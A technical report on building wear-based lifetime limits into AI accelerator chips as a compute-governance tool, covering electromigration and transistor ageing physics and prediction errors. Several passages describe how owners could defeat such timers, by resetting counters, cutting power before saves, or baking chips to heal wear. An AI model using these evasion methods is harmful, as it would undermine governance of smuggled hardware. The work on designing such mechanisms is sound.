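# Hardware mechanisms that limit the operating lifetime of AI accelerators

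## What is a chip with a bounded operating lifetime, and why consider one for AI?

A chip with a bounded operating lifetime is an integrated circuit designed to stop working after a set amount of use. *Bounded-Lifetime Integrated Circuits* (Gupta and Kahng, 2008) proposed such chips for products like personal computers and mobile phones, and suggested that the slow physical damage a chip suffers while it runs could serve as the timer. The same idea could in principle apply to AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI accelerators include tensor processing units, graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and more specialised circuits for running finished models.

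The reason to consider a bounded lifetime for AI chips is that control over an accelerator mostly ends once it is sold. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and its licences for sales to China require sellers to identify downstream users and restrict resale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges such conditions very hard to enforce, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real owners. Smuggling was already under way when the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Export controls also don't limit what a chip can do once it has been smuggled, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out, so its new owner can run it for years.

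Switching such a chip off remotely is difficult. Authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this requirement first among its technical interventions. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and without an internet connection. He proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving operating licences (signed permissions that expire). A wear-based limit would also make the chip stop by default, but without any messages. However, the end date would be largely fixed at the factory, so a regulator who learned of a theft could not bring it forward, and an honest owner could not easily have it postponed.

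### Transistors, wires and memory

An H100 contains 80 billion transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on and off, and layers of metal wire that connect them, and both wear out. Current gradually displaces metal atoms in a wire and can eventually break it (electromigration). Voltage and heat slow transistors down (bias temperature instability), and long electrical stress can destroy the thin insulating layer inside a transistor. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of chip ageing, reports that transistors and wires degrade faster in chips with smaller features and at higher temperatures and voltages, and identifies AI computing as a demanding use.

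Designers normally allow for wear by adding a guardband, a margin of spare speed or voltage that lets an aged chip keep working. A wear-based lifetime limit would keep the main circuits in working order and add a few small circuits designed to age at a planned rate.

A chip that limits its total use also needs a record of that use that survives a power cut. Otherwise, an owner could reset the count by switching the chip off and on. Most of a chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the record has to be kept in non-volatile memory, such as flash memory or fuses that the chip can blow once and never restore.

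The owner may also try to interfere with the record directly, which tamper resistance makes harder. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call a measure tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof only if it defeats every attacker who matters. A tamper-evident measure does not prevent tampering but leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply. Most chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the likely attacker is the user, who has physical access to the chip. CNAS warns that makers of commercial chip security do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with that access.

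### Three things a designer could limit

Gupta and Kahng distinguished three kinds of limit. A powered-use limit caps the total time a chip is switched on, added up across all periods of use. A calendar limit counts time from manufacture or first activation, including time when the chip is off. A session limit caps each continuous period of use and resets every time the chip is powered on.

A session limit is easy to build with a counter that resets at power-on, but it would do little to constrain an owner who can restart the chip. A calendar limit would probably suit a government best, since even chips in storage would expire, but Gupta and Kahng knew of no mechanism that keeps time without any power supply.

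Gupta and Kahng considered a timer based on a capacitor charged once at the factory, which then slowly leaks. A capacitance *C* draining through a resistance *R* takes about 2.3*RC* to lose 90% of its voltage. Even with a resistance of a trillion ohms, a three-year timer would need a capacitance of about 41 microfarads, some forty million times that of a one-picofarad capacitor. Gupta and Kahng set the idea aside because the capacitor would be too large unless someone found a way to recharge it.

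That left powered use, which the rest of the paper covers. In practice, a limit on powered use differs greatly from a calendar limit. Suppose the limit is 26,000 powered hours. A chip that runs around the clock stops after about three years, one that runs half the time lasts about six, and one stored in a warehouse keeps its whole allowance. Because a hot chip ages faster than a cool one, a wear-based timer measures accumulated stress, which only approximates hours of use.

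### The trigger and the disabling circuit

Any such mechanism needs a lifetime trigger, which determines when the chip's permitted lifetime is over, and a disabling circuit, which then stops the chip. Gupta and Kahng considered the disabling circuit the easy part. It can cut power to blocks of the chip (power gating), stop the clock signal that paces the chip's operations (clock gating), or apply an excessive voltage to the silicon under the transistors so that they no longer switch correctly (excess body biasing).

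The trigger is the hard half, and the paper proposes building it around wires or transistors that wear out. It requires any candidate design to stay dependable even though wear is sensitive to conditions such as temperature, cope with differences between manufactured chips, use a reasonable amount of chip area and power, and be tunable to different lifetimes. It also calls for circuits that fit standard manufacturing processes, and for several wear mechanisms side by side so that no single attack would defeat them all. The two-page paper sketches circuits but reports no measurements from a working chip, so it establishes a concept and very little about performance.

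A simpler way to limit a chip's lifetime would be to count clock ticks whenever the power is on and stop the chip at a fixed total. Gupta and Kahng objected that the total has to be stored in non-volatile memory, which not every chip has, and that attackers already knew many ways to corrupt such memory and return a count to an earlier value. Some of these reset attacks are semi-invasive, meaning that the attacker opens the chip's package but does not cut into the circuits. An owner could also time power cuts to keep use out of the saved count. If a chip copies its count into flash memory once an hour, cutting the power just before each copy could lose most of an hour's use every time, unless the design guards against it.

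A wear-based timer records use as physical damage. To regain the used hours, an attacker would have to repair a wire or rejuvenate a transistor, whereas with a counter he would only have to change a stored number. This advantage is limited, because some transistor ageing heals when the stress stops. Counters can also be made partly irreversible. O'Gara and colleagues suggest recording a count by burning fuses one after another, though they think this is practical only for rare events. Gupta and Kahng were still looking for ways to make counter-based timers secure and to age a circuit while it is switched off.

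### Where the idea stands

Gupta and Kahng's motives were commercial. An expiry date would let manufacturers sell access to hardware by time or by use, and they would no longer have to support old versions of their products. It would also allow smaller guardbands, the margins that designers add to allow for effects such as transistor ageing. In the 90-nanometre manufacturing of the time, designing for ten years of ageing typically added 10–15% to the circuit delays that designers had to assume, against 4–5% for three years. An earlier study that they cite estimated that ten-year reliability required 8.7% more circuit area on average. Chipmakers have since replaced that technology, so we can infer from these figures that a shorter lifetime saves something, but not how much it would save on a modern accelerator.

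They also named cases where an expiry date might be of no interest, including life-critical devices such as pacemakers and products that a central server can disable. The second exception covers an accelerator in a cooperative data centre, where the cloud provider can close the customer's account. A server cannot disable a smuggled chip running offline, and that case would make the idea worth reconsidering for AI.

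AI governance researchers do not seem to have looked into this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed proposals from 2022 to 2026, merged the overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms, and rated each for readiness. A mechanism is "deployable" if working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if engineering effort would suffice, "needs R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear route to building it.

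| Function | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Software that recognises AI training from its computing patterns | Deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on buyers of computing time | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Power consumption | Deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI |
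| Monitoring | Meters on the chip that count operations | Needs R&D |
| Monitoring | Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; needs R&D in hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term; deployable for trade data |
| Verification | Reports on workloads from a protected area of the chip | Needs R&D |
| Verification | Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs R&D |
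| Verification | A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs R&D |
| Verification | Remote checks tied to cryptographic licences | Near-term on commercial hardware; needs R&D against strong attackers |
| Verification | Training runs that several parties must approve | Speculative |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Denial of access by cloud providers | Deployable |
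| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it |
| Enforcement | Off-switches built into the chip | Needs R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote slowing or disabling | Needs R&D; politically speculative |
| Enforcement | Export controls | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing and registration of large training runs | Deployable for reporting; needs R&D in hardware |
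| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Deployable in part; near-term in full |

None of the 20 uses wear. The closest is a feature of the guarantee processor, which can blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable the chip if its sensors detect an intrusion. That damage is physical, but it happens only in response to an attack, not through ordinary use. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work and would not cover secret or proprietary designs.

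Five searches of preprints and the web in October 2026 also found no AI governance paper that proposes to limit accelerators by building in wear. Several papers discuss related mechanisms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe tamper-proof caps on the number of operations a chip may perform. O'Gara and colleagues mention counters that deactivate a chip once it passes a threshold. They also list ways for a chip to destroy itself when someone tampers with it, including a thin reactive layer on the silicon that a stored electric charge ignites. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to combine tamper-proofing with self-destruction as a research question.

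Lifetime limits may have been neglected partly because researchers have been moving towards finer control. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls even a kill switch too drastic, since not every threat requires a complete halt and a shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. A lifetime limit is blunter still, because it would stop every chip that carries it, whatever the owner had been doing.

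O'Gara and colleagues come closest to the idea of a bounded operating lifetime in a remark about existing chips. They write that if accelerators last around three years, or if owners replace them every two, the hardware has an "inbuilt planned obsolescence". They value this for security because attackers have less time to find a way around a chip's protections, and have to start again when the next generation arrives with known vulnerabilities fixed. They take the short lifetime as given and do not propose enforcing it on owners who want to keep using old chips.

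## How does electromigration break a wire, and how well can the time be predicted?

One of the timers that Gupta and Kahng proposed is a set of thin wires that electromigration breaks one after another. The timer is useful only if its designer knows roughly when each wire will break. Engineers have studied electromigration in chips since the 1960s, but almost always to prevent it, so they developed methods for making wires that outlast the product.

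### From moving atoms to a broken wire

Electrons flowing through a wire collide with its metal atoms and push them along, an effect called the electron wind. The electrons enter at one end of the wire, the cathode, and leave at the other, the anode, so atoms slowly drift towards the anode. In *Invited*, a review of methods for analysing electromigration, Sapatnekar (2026) explains that atoms in copper wires travel mainly along the top surface and the boundaries between grains, the small crystals that make up the metal.

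A barrier layer at each end of a copper wire keeps atoms from crossing into the next layer of wiring. Atoms that leave the cathode are therefore not replaced, and those that arrive at the anode accumulate there. This puts the metal near the cathode under tension and the metal near the anode under compression. The wire also starts with some stress, because it and the materials around it shrink by different amounts as the chip cools after manufacture.

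When the tension passes a critical value, a small hole, or void, opens in the metal. Compressed metal at the anode can also squeeze out of the wire, but in copper wires made by the dual-damascene process, voids form much faster, according to *Chip-Level Electromigration Reliability Evaluation with Multiple On-Die Variation Effects* (Airani and Guttal, 2017).

At first the void only raises the wire's resistance, because current can still pass through the thin layers around the copper. As the void grows, the same current flows through less metal, so the current density (current per unit of cross-section) rises there and speeds up the damage, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering. Eventually the resistance is so high that the wire is effectively broken.

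Engineers usually count a wire as failed once its resistance has risen by 10%, but a chip can survive many such failures. In a power grid, for example, current can take another route when one wire fails, although the remaining wires then carry more current and wear out sooner.

The moment of failure is not always clear either. In accelerated tests, the resistance often crosses the failure threshold and then recovers, sometimes many times before the wire opens, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design. One conjecture is that the high stress drives copper atoms from further upstream back into the void. The magazine calls these "false failures" because they arise under unrealistic test conditions.

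### Why some wires never break

As atoms accumulate towards the anode, the difference in stress along the wire pushes them back. This back-stress grows until it balances the electron wind, unless a void opens first. In a short wire, the two balance while the tension at the cathode is still too low to open a void, so the wire can carry that current indefinitely. The length below which a wire is safe at a given current density is called the Blech length, after I. A. Blech, who described the effect in 1976.

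What matters is the product of the current density *J* and the wire's length *L*. For a single straight wire, Sapatnekar gives the threshold as:

(JL)crit = 2Ωσ / (eZρ)

Here Ω is the volume of one atom, σ is the critical stress at which a void opens, *e* is the charge of an electron, *Z* measures how strongly the electron wind pushes on an atom, and ρ is the metal's resistivity. Doubling the current density halves the Blech length.

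*Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (Dingari and Heskett, 2026) calculates a threshold of 936 amperes per centimetre for aluminium wires containing a little copper, a type common in the 1990s. The Blech length is then 4.7 micrometres at 2 million amperes per square centimetre (MA/cm²). In the paper's simulations, every wire shorter than 4 micrometres survived and every wire of 5 micrometres or more failed. With the paper's values for copper, the formula gives a threshold of about 2,700 amperes per centimetre and a Blech length of 13 micrometres at the same current density.

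Gupta and Kahng noted that a wire meant to fail must be longer than the Blech length. It should be longer by a good margin, because the threshold is uncertain. Dingari and Heskett assumed a critical stress of 150 megapascals for their aluminium wires, but their source gives a range from 100 megapascals to 1 gigapascal. At the top of that range, the Blech length would be almost seven times as long as at 150 megapascals.

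Even a long wire may not fail if spare metal can replace the atoms it loses. Dingari and Heskett simulated wide aluminium wires, 280 micrometres long, whose ends joined large metal pads that could supply and absorb atoms. At 1 MA/cm², 70% of the wires without copper never formed a void, although *JL* was about thirty times the threshold. With 0.5% copper, all of them failed. Chip designers sometimes add a stub of unused metal next to the cathode to feed atoms into the region that is losing them.

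Branches and joints make failure times even harder to predict. Sapatnekar describes measurements on two wire segments in series that carried different currents in the same direction. The segment nearer the cathode broke first, even when its current density was lower, because stress builds up across the whole length rather than separately in each segment. Failure is probably easiest to predict in a straight, unbranched wire with blocked ends, which is close to what engineers normally test.

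### Black's equation

Most industrial checks still rely on an equation that J. R. Black published in 1969:

t = (A / J^n) exp(E / kT)

- *t* is the typical time to failure. Black used the median, but engineers now more often use the mean.
- *A* is a constant that depends on the metal and the shape of the wire.
- *J* is the current density.
- *n* is the current-density exponent, which sets how strongly the lifetime depends on current.
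- *E* is the activation energy, the energy barrier an atom has to overcome in order to move, in electronvolts (eV).
- *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- *T* is the wire's absolute temperature in kelvins.

Black derived *n* = 2, and later work put it between 1 and 2. The value depends on whether a void takes longer to form or to grow. Before a void exists, the tension at the cathode grows in proportion to the current density and to the square root of time. Doubling the current density therefore cuts the time to reach the critical stress to a quarter, which corresponds to *n* = 2. Once a void has formed, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to the current density, which corresponds to *n* = 1. A wire's total life is the sum of the two periods, so a measured exponent can fall between 1 and 2. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* gives *n* as 1–2 for copper and 2–3 for aluminium,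 and an activation energy of 0.8–1.2 eV for copper.

Take a copper wire with *n* = 2 and *E* = 0.9 eV that lasts three years at 105 °C. Cooling it to 85 °C at the same current density lengthens its life by a factor of

exp[(0.9 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/358.15 − 1/378.15)] ≈ 4.7

or to about 14 years. Halving the current density at 105 °C lengthens its life by a factor of 2² = 4, to 12 years. Doing both gives about 56 years.

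These factors depend heavily on the parameters. The same 20-degree cooling would multiply the wire's life by 3.9 with an activation energy of 0.8 eV, and by 7.8 with 1.2 eV. With *n* = 1, halving the current density would only double the wire's life. At 0.9 eV, a temperature error of one degree near 105 °C changes the predicted life by about 7%.

Current heats the wire it flows through, so reducing the current also cools the wire and extends its life by more than the exponent alone would suggest. Nearby transistors also heat the wire, by an amount that depends on what the chip is doing. Sapatnekar notes that assuming the worst temperature throughout gives very pessimistic lifetime estimates if the chip rarely runs that hot. In ordinary chips, this pessimism sacrifices some area or speed, but a wire used as a timer would break much later than intended.

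### How accelerated tests measure the lifetime

Wires can take years to fail in normal use, so engineers run high currents through simple test wires at high temperatures to make them fail within hours or days. They then use Black's equation to estimate the lifetime in normal use. Some test chips have small heaters next to the wires, which raise the metal above 300 °C without ageing the transistors that supply the current.

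Taking logarithms turns Black's equation into a sum:

ln t = ln A − n ln J + E / kT

Engineers find *n* by testing wires at several current densities and the same temperature, then measuring how steeply ln *t* falls as ln *J* rises. They find *E* by varying the temperature at a fixed current density. To measure the spread in failure times, they test many identical wires under identical conditions. The times typically follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, also written σ, measures the spread.

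In Dingari and Heskett's simulations of wide aluminium wires with 0.5% copper and blocked ends, the time to form a void had a spread of about 0.20 at 3 MA/cm², and 1% of the wires had formed one by 60% of the median time. If the median were three years, the first 1% would fail by about 1.8 years, and a lognormal distribution with this spread would leave 1% intact after about 4.8 years. The times vary because the stress that opens the void builds up within a micrometre or two of the cathode, so a wire's life depends on the first grain or two, which differ from wire to wire. Real spreads are probably wider, because the simulation left out one source of variation between grains and stopped when the void formed. A timer could combine many wires to average out some of this variation.

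### How far the predictions can be trusted

Extrapolating from the test to normal use magnifies any error in the parameters. Suppose a wire fails after two hours at 300 °C. With *E* = 0.9 eV, Black's equation predicts that it would last about 2.8 years at 105 °C and the same current density. If the true value of *E* is 0.8 eV, the wire would last about one year, and if it is 1.0 eV, the wire would last almost eight. Extrapolating the current can add further error. If the test used ten times the normal current density, an exponent of 1 multiplies the predicted lifetime by 10, and an exponent of 2 multiplies it by 100.

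The parameters may also change between test and use. Dingari and Heskett fitted Black's equation to simulated failures at 250–300 °C and 4–6 MA/cm², then used it to predict the median lifetime at 150 or 200 °C and 1 or 2 MA/cm². For the wide and narrow wires with blocked ends and at most 0.5% copper, the predictions were within about 10% of the simulated lifetimes. With 2% copper, the predictions at 150 °C were more than twice the simulated lifetimes. Much of that copper is in solid particles at low temperatures and dissolves at high ones, so the activation energy measured in a hot test does not apply to a cooler wire.

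The largest errors were in the other direction and came from "near-bamboo" wires, in which many grains span the full width, like the sections of a bamboo stem, and slow the atoms down. At 1 MA/cm², these wires lasted between 22 and 7,300 times longer than Black's equation predicted. Some failed early and others lasted a very long time, a split that did not appear at the higher test currents. A lifetime limit that relied on such wires failing might never take effect.

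These results come from a one-dimensional model of aluminium wires, which did not fully match the real wires that Dingari and Heskett compared it with. Five wide wires at 200 °C and 2 MA/cm² failed after about six days. Six narrow wires at the same temperature and 5 MA/cm² failed after about eleven. With the same constant *A* and an exponent of 2, the narrow wires should have failed in about a sixth of the time, yet they lasted almost twice as long. *A* may have differed between the two groups because their widths and copper contents differed, but the model included both differences and still did not reproduce the narrow wires' longer lives. A designer would have to test the exact type of wire that the timer will use.

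Keller, Read and colleagues (2011) were more optimistic. In *Electromigration of Cu Interconnects Under AC and DC Test Conditions*, they concluded from experiments on copper wires that accelerated tests predict lifetimes in normal use well. But their evidence was that interruptions and alternating currents made no measurable difference to how long the wires lasted under steady current. This removes one worry about the tests, but it does not show that *n* and *E* are the same under normal operating conditions as in the tests.

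More detailed models calculate how stress builds up over time, and they now run quickly even for complicated wiring. But according to Sapatnekar, the industry has not adopted them, and few researchers have calibrated them against measurements. For now, someone designing a timer would have to rely on Black's equation or do much of that calibration first.

### What happens when the current reverses or stops

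Reversing the current pushes atoms back the way they came and undoes part of the damage. Engineers account for this with an effective current density at each end of the wire:

J(effective) = J(forward) − r × J(reverse)

The recovery factor *r* is 1 if a reverse current repairs as much damage as an equal forward current causes. If the two currents are equal and *r* is 0.9, the effective current density is a tenth of the forward one. With *n* = 2, the wire then lasts a hundred times longer than it would under a steady forward current. Electromigration therefore mostly threatens wires that carry current in one direction, such as those that supply power. A timer wire would also need to carry current in one direction.

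Experiments support the general pattern. *Power regulation and electromigration in platinum microwires* (2018) reported that wires lasted much longer under alternating current, although it tested only five that way. A strong enough alternating current can still destroy a wire. In *Micrometer-width damascene copper conductors at e10 MA/cm2*, Read and Geiss applied alternating and direct currents of about 10 MA/cm² to copper wires. The wires heated up strongly and typically failed after 100 seconds to 28 hours. Their lifetimes varied with the size of the temperature swings, which suggests that repeated heating and cooling did much of the damage.

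The effect of stopping the current is less clear. In theory, the back-stress then drives atoms back towards the cathode, because no electron wind opposes it. Sapatnekar expects some recovery when a chip is off or in sleep mode, but says that few researchers have studied it. Keller and colleagues found no measurable benefit from switching the current on and off, and concluded that only the total time under direct current mattered.

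Temperature may explain part of the difference, because healing requires atoms to move. With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, atoms diffuse more than 1,600 times faster at 105 °C than at 25 °C. An unpowered chip at room temperature would therefore heal very little, while a wire kept hot without current could recover much faster. Slow healing at room temperature is an advantage for a limit on powered use, because time in storage would restore little of the used allowance.

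### Newer metals and smaller wires

Electromigration is also becoming a problem outside the chip, in the dense connections between chips that share a package, where high temperatures speed it up. Inside the chip, smaller wires wear out faster, which should in principle make it easier to build a wire that breaks within a few years.

The grain structure of small wires makes the timing harder to predict. According to Dingari and Heskett, wires in the most advanced chips, including the buried rails that bring in power from the back of the chip, have only a few grains across their width. This makes them bamboo or near-bamboo wires, the type for which the simulated extrapolation was most wrong. Dingari and Heskett also cite measurements on copper wires with a cobalt-based cap, in which the activation energy ranged from 0.72 eV for wires with many small grains to 2.2 eV for near-bamboo wires. At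 those energies, cooling from 105 °C to 85 °C would multiply the life of the small-grained wires by 3.4 and that of the near-bamboo wires by about 43.

Chipmakers may also replace copper in the smallest wires. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) explains that copper's resistivity rises steeply at around 25 nanometres, whereas the resistivity of ruthenium and molybdenum rises less, and neither metal needs a barrier layer. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) attributes ruthenium's inherent resistance to electromigration to the strong bonds between its atoms. Sankaran, Moors and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations*, calculated that several aluminium alloys could also conduct better and be more reliable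 than copper at small sizes.

A ruthenium wire would make a poor timer if it hardly wears out at normal currents. But chipmakers would probably replace copper with ruthenium in only part of the wiring at first. The Belgian research centre imec (2025) presented ruthenium lines spaced 16 nanometres apart, intended for the first metal layer above the transistors in the A7 chip generation and later ones. If higher layers stay copper, a designer could put the timer there. Wires in those layers are usually thicker, so the designer would have to make the timer wire narrower or run more current through it for it to wear out in time.

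## How do transistors age, and how much of the damage heals?

A hardware lifetime limit could use transistors that slow down instead of a wire that breaks. This slowing, called bias temperature instability (BTI), begins as soon as a chip is in use, and a circuit can measure it. Part of the damage heals once the transistor is no longer under voltage, which is a drawback for a timer. Researchers have long disagreed about why it heals, and the answer affects how much used operating time a chip would regain while it is off.

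### What voltage and heat do to the insulator

A transistor's gate controls the current through a strip of silicon called the channel. An insulating layer a few nanometres thick separates the two. A voltage on the gate draws charge carriers into the channel and switches the transistor on. The carriers are electrons in an n-type transistor and holes (missing electrons that act like positive charges) in a p-type transistor, where a negative gate voltage attracts them.

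While a p-type transistor is on, some of the holes help to break chemical bonds where the silicon meets the insulator, and others get stuck in defects inside the insulator. Positive charge builds up and counteracts the negative gate voltage. The transistor then needs a stronger gate voltage to switch on, so its threshold voltage has risen in magnitude. Heat speeds up this effect, which is called negative BTI, or NBTI. In n-type transistors, electrons get stuck instead, which is called positive BTI. *Device Aging* (Kraak, Taouil and colleagues, 2018) reports that positive BTI became a concern when chipmakers introduced metal gates and new "high-k" insulators.

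The shift is small. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, put it at about 50 millivolts (mV) after ten years. It slows the transistor because the current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, use this relation for the switching delay:

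delay ∝ V / [μ (V − Vth)^1.3]

Here *V* is the supply voltage, *Vth* is the magnitude of the threshold voltage, and μ measures how easily carriers move through the channel. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) uses a supply of 0.8 volts and a threshold of 0.45 volts for a 22-nanometre process. At these values, a 50 mV rise in the threshold lengthens the delay by 22%. With a supply of 0.6 volts, the same rise lengthens it by 69%.

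A slower transistor still works. The chip makes an error only when a signal passes through so many slow transistors that it arrives after the clock tick that should have recorded it, and the circuit keeps the old value. A transistor therefore has no natural end of life, and engineers have to choose a criterion. One common choice is a 30 mV shift in threshold voltage. Heidary and Joardar cite others that range from a 10% to a 25% loss of current, but use 50% in their own simulations. A timer's designer would also have to choose the level at which it fires.

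### Hydrogen or trapped charge?

One account of NBTI, reaction–diffusion, goes back to a 1977 paper by Jeppson and Svensson. Where the silicon meets the insulator, hydrogen atoms cap silicon bonds that would otherwise dangle. Under stress, some of the hydrogen breaks off (the reaction) and moves away (the diffusion), leaving dangling bonds that hold charge. Diffusion is the slow step, so it determines how fast the transistor ages. When the stress ends, hydrogen diffuses back and caps the bonds again.

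According to the charge-trapping account, most of the defects are in the insulator from the beginning. Each one captures a hole under stress and releases it afterwards. The typical capture and release times vary from defect to defect, ranging from microseconds to longer than anyone has measured. The fast defects fill before the slow ones, so the threshold rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

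Both accounts can reproduce the slow rise under constant stress, but they disagree about healing. In Grasser, Kaczer and colleagues (2011), in *The Paradigm Shift in Understanding the Bias Temperature Instability*, the approximate reaction–diffusion prediction is:

fraction of the shift that remains = 1 / [1 + (rest time / stress time)^(1/2)]

Half the shift should heal once the transistor has rested for as long as it was stressed. After three years of continuous use, a month off would heal 14% of the shift, and three years off would heal half. Very little should heal at the start of the rest. After 10,000 seconds of stress, only 1% would heal in the first second.

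In measurements, however, Grasser and colleagues found that healing was already well under way within microseconds and then continued roughly logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in rest time healing a similar amount of damage. Briefly applying a positive voltage to the gate also sped up healing considerably, which would be expected if the damage involved trapped charges but not if healing depended on neutral hydrogen molecules.

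Defenders of the reaction–diffusion model reply that holes do get trapped, but that trapping finishes within about a second and hydrogen governs everything afterwards. If so, the healing curve should have a bump where one process takes over from the other. Grasser and colleagues write that nobody has ever observed one.

Grasser, Rott and colleagues later ran a more direct test in *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014). They used transistors of 150 by 100 nanometres, so small that the threshold voltage jumps visibly whenever a single defect releases its charge. They stressed each transistor for times ranging from 10 microseconds to 1,000 seconds, let it rest for 1,000 seconds, and repeated every cycle 100 times. One experiment took about 12 days, and they ran about 20 on four transistors.

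Each defect had a fixed average release time, which changed with temperature but not with the length of the stress. If diffusion controlled the release times, they should have been widely spread and should have shifted later after longer stress. The measurements showed no sign of a contribution from diffusion.

This is strong evidence about how small transistors heal, although it comes from a group that favours charge trapping and tested only one manufacturing process. Parihar, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Resolution of disputes concerning the physical mechanism and DC/AC stress/recovery modeling*, still named defects at the silicon surface as a cause. Stathis (2018), in *The physics of NBTI*, wrote that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism despite thousands of publications. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* reports that reaction–diffusion fails to explain fast healing in very small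 transistors, but that researchers have matched an extended version to measurements on several modern transistor types. Mashburn and colleagues still calculate ageing with reaction–diffusion models, as do Heidary and Joardar. Those models may be adequate for a chip that runs all the time, but the simple healing formula above would be a poor guide for one that spends long periods switched off.

### The part that heals and the part that stays

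Engineers usually divide the shift into a recoverable part and a "permanent" part. The two are hard to separate because the recoverable part masks the permanent one and can take a very long time to fade. In *Gate-Sided Hydrogen Release as the Origin of “Permanent” NBTI Degradation*, Grasser, Waltl and colleagues (2016) used a practical definition of "permanent". After stressing a transistor, they let it recover, typically for 100 seconds, then swept the gate voltage up and down ten times to drive out much of the trapped charge. They defined the remaining shift as permanent.

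By this definition, the permanent part was only about a tenth of the total shift after 200,000 seconds (2.3 days) of stress at 125 °C and 2.1 volts (the normal voltage for that technology is 1.5 volts). During 1.4 days of rest, 78% of the total shift healed, compared with 14% of the permanent part. By the reaction–diffusion formula, 44% of the total shift would have healed.

However, the permanent part grew faster, roughly as the stress time to the power 0.25, while the total grew as the stress time to the power 0.11. If both trends continued for ten years, the permanent part would reach about a quarter of the total. In the researchers' model, though, the permanent part levels off, and they concluded that it was unlikely to dominate after ten years at 125 °C.

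Grasser and colleagues stressed three transistors in bursts of 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, with 100 seconds of rest after each burst. At the same total stress time, all three had the same permanent shift, which is a useful property for a limit on powered use. The full shift also depends on how long the transistor has just rested, so a timer that read only the permanent part would come closer to counting hours of use. But it would have to detect a much smaller signal and clear away the recoverable charge before every reading.

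In their 2014 paper, Grasser and colleagues note that "permanent" damage could simply refer to defects whose release times are longer than the experiment. Enough heat removes most of this damage too. In the 2016 experiments, an hour at 350 °C with a positive voltage on the gate nearly restored a transistor's original threshold, so baking is a possible reset attack. The same bake with no gate voltage caused some new damage, about 8 mV in one series of tests.

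Transistors would heal much more slowly in ordinary storage. The 2011 paper gives activation energies of about 0.5 to 1 electronvolt for the capture and release of charge. At those values, a defect releases its charge between 60 and 3,800 times more slowly at 25 °C than at 105 °C. Some healing would still occur in a warehouse because many defects release their charge quickly, but the slower ones would keep theirs far longer than in a hot chip.

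Individual transistors also heal in very different ways. In the 2014 experiments, one transistor hardly recovered between 10 and 1,000 seconds after the stress ended. Another recovered strongly in that period but had barely changed between a millisecond and 10 seconds. A timer that relied on one very small transistor would depend on the few defects that transistor happened to contain. In the smallest transistors, a single defect can shift the threshold by more than 30 mV, which is as much as the common criterion allows over a transistor's whole lifetime.

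### What the power law means for a timer

Under constant stress, the shift follows a power law:

shift = A t^n

Here *t* is the stress time, *n* is the time exponent, and *A* depends on the transistor, the voltage and the temperature. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* gives *n* as 0.17, and Mashburn and colleagues use about 1/6. Grasser and colleagues also measured 1/6 in 2014, when they read the threshold 100 microseconds after the stress ended. The exponent of 0.11 from 2016 came from readings after one microsecond. Charge that escapes between one and 100 microseconds may explain part of the difference.

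A timer that fires when the shift reaches a fixed level *S* will fire at:

t = (S / A)^(1/n)

With *n* = 1/6, the firing time depends on the sixth power of *S*/*A*. The timer fires at 0.56 times its target time if *A* is 10% higher than the designer expected, and at 1.9 times if *A* is 10% lower. The table shows how these errors change a three-year limit.

| What the timer reads | *n* | Fires if *A* is 10% too high | Fires if *A* is 10% too low |
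|---|---|---|---|
| Total shift, after one microsecond | 0.11 | 1.3 years | 7.8 years |
| Total shift, commonly used exponent | 1/6 | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
| Permanent part | 0.25 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |

Errors of this size are likely. In the 2014 paper, the average shift of 27 small transistors followed the same course over time as that of a large one, but was about 30% bigger. A timer calibrated on the large transistor but built from small ones would fire after about a fifth of the intended time.

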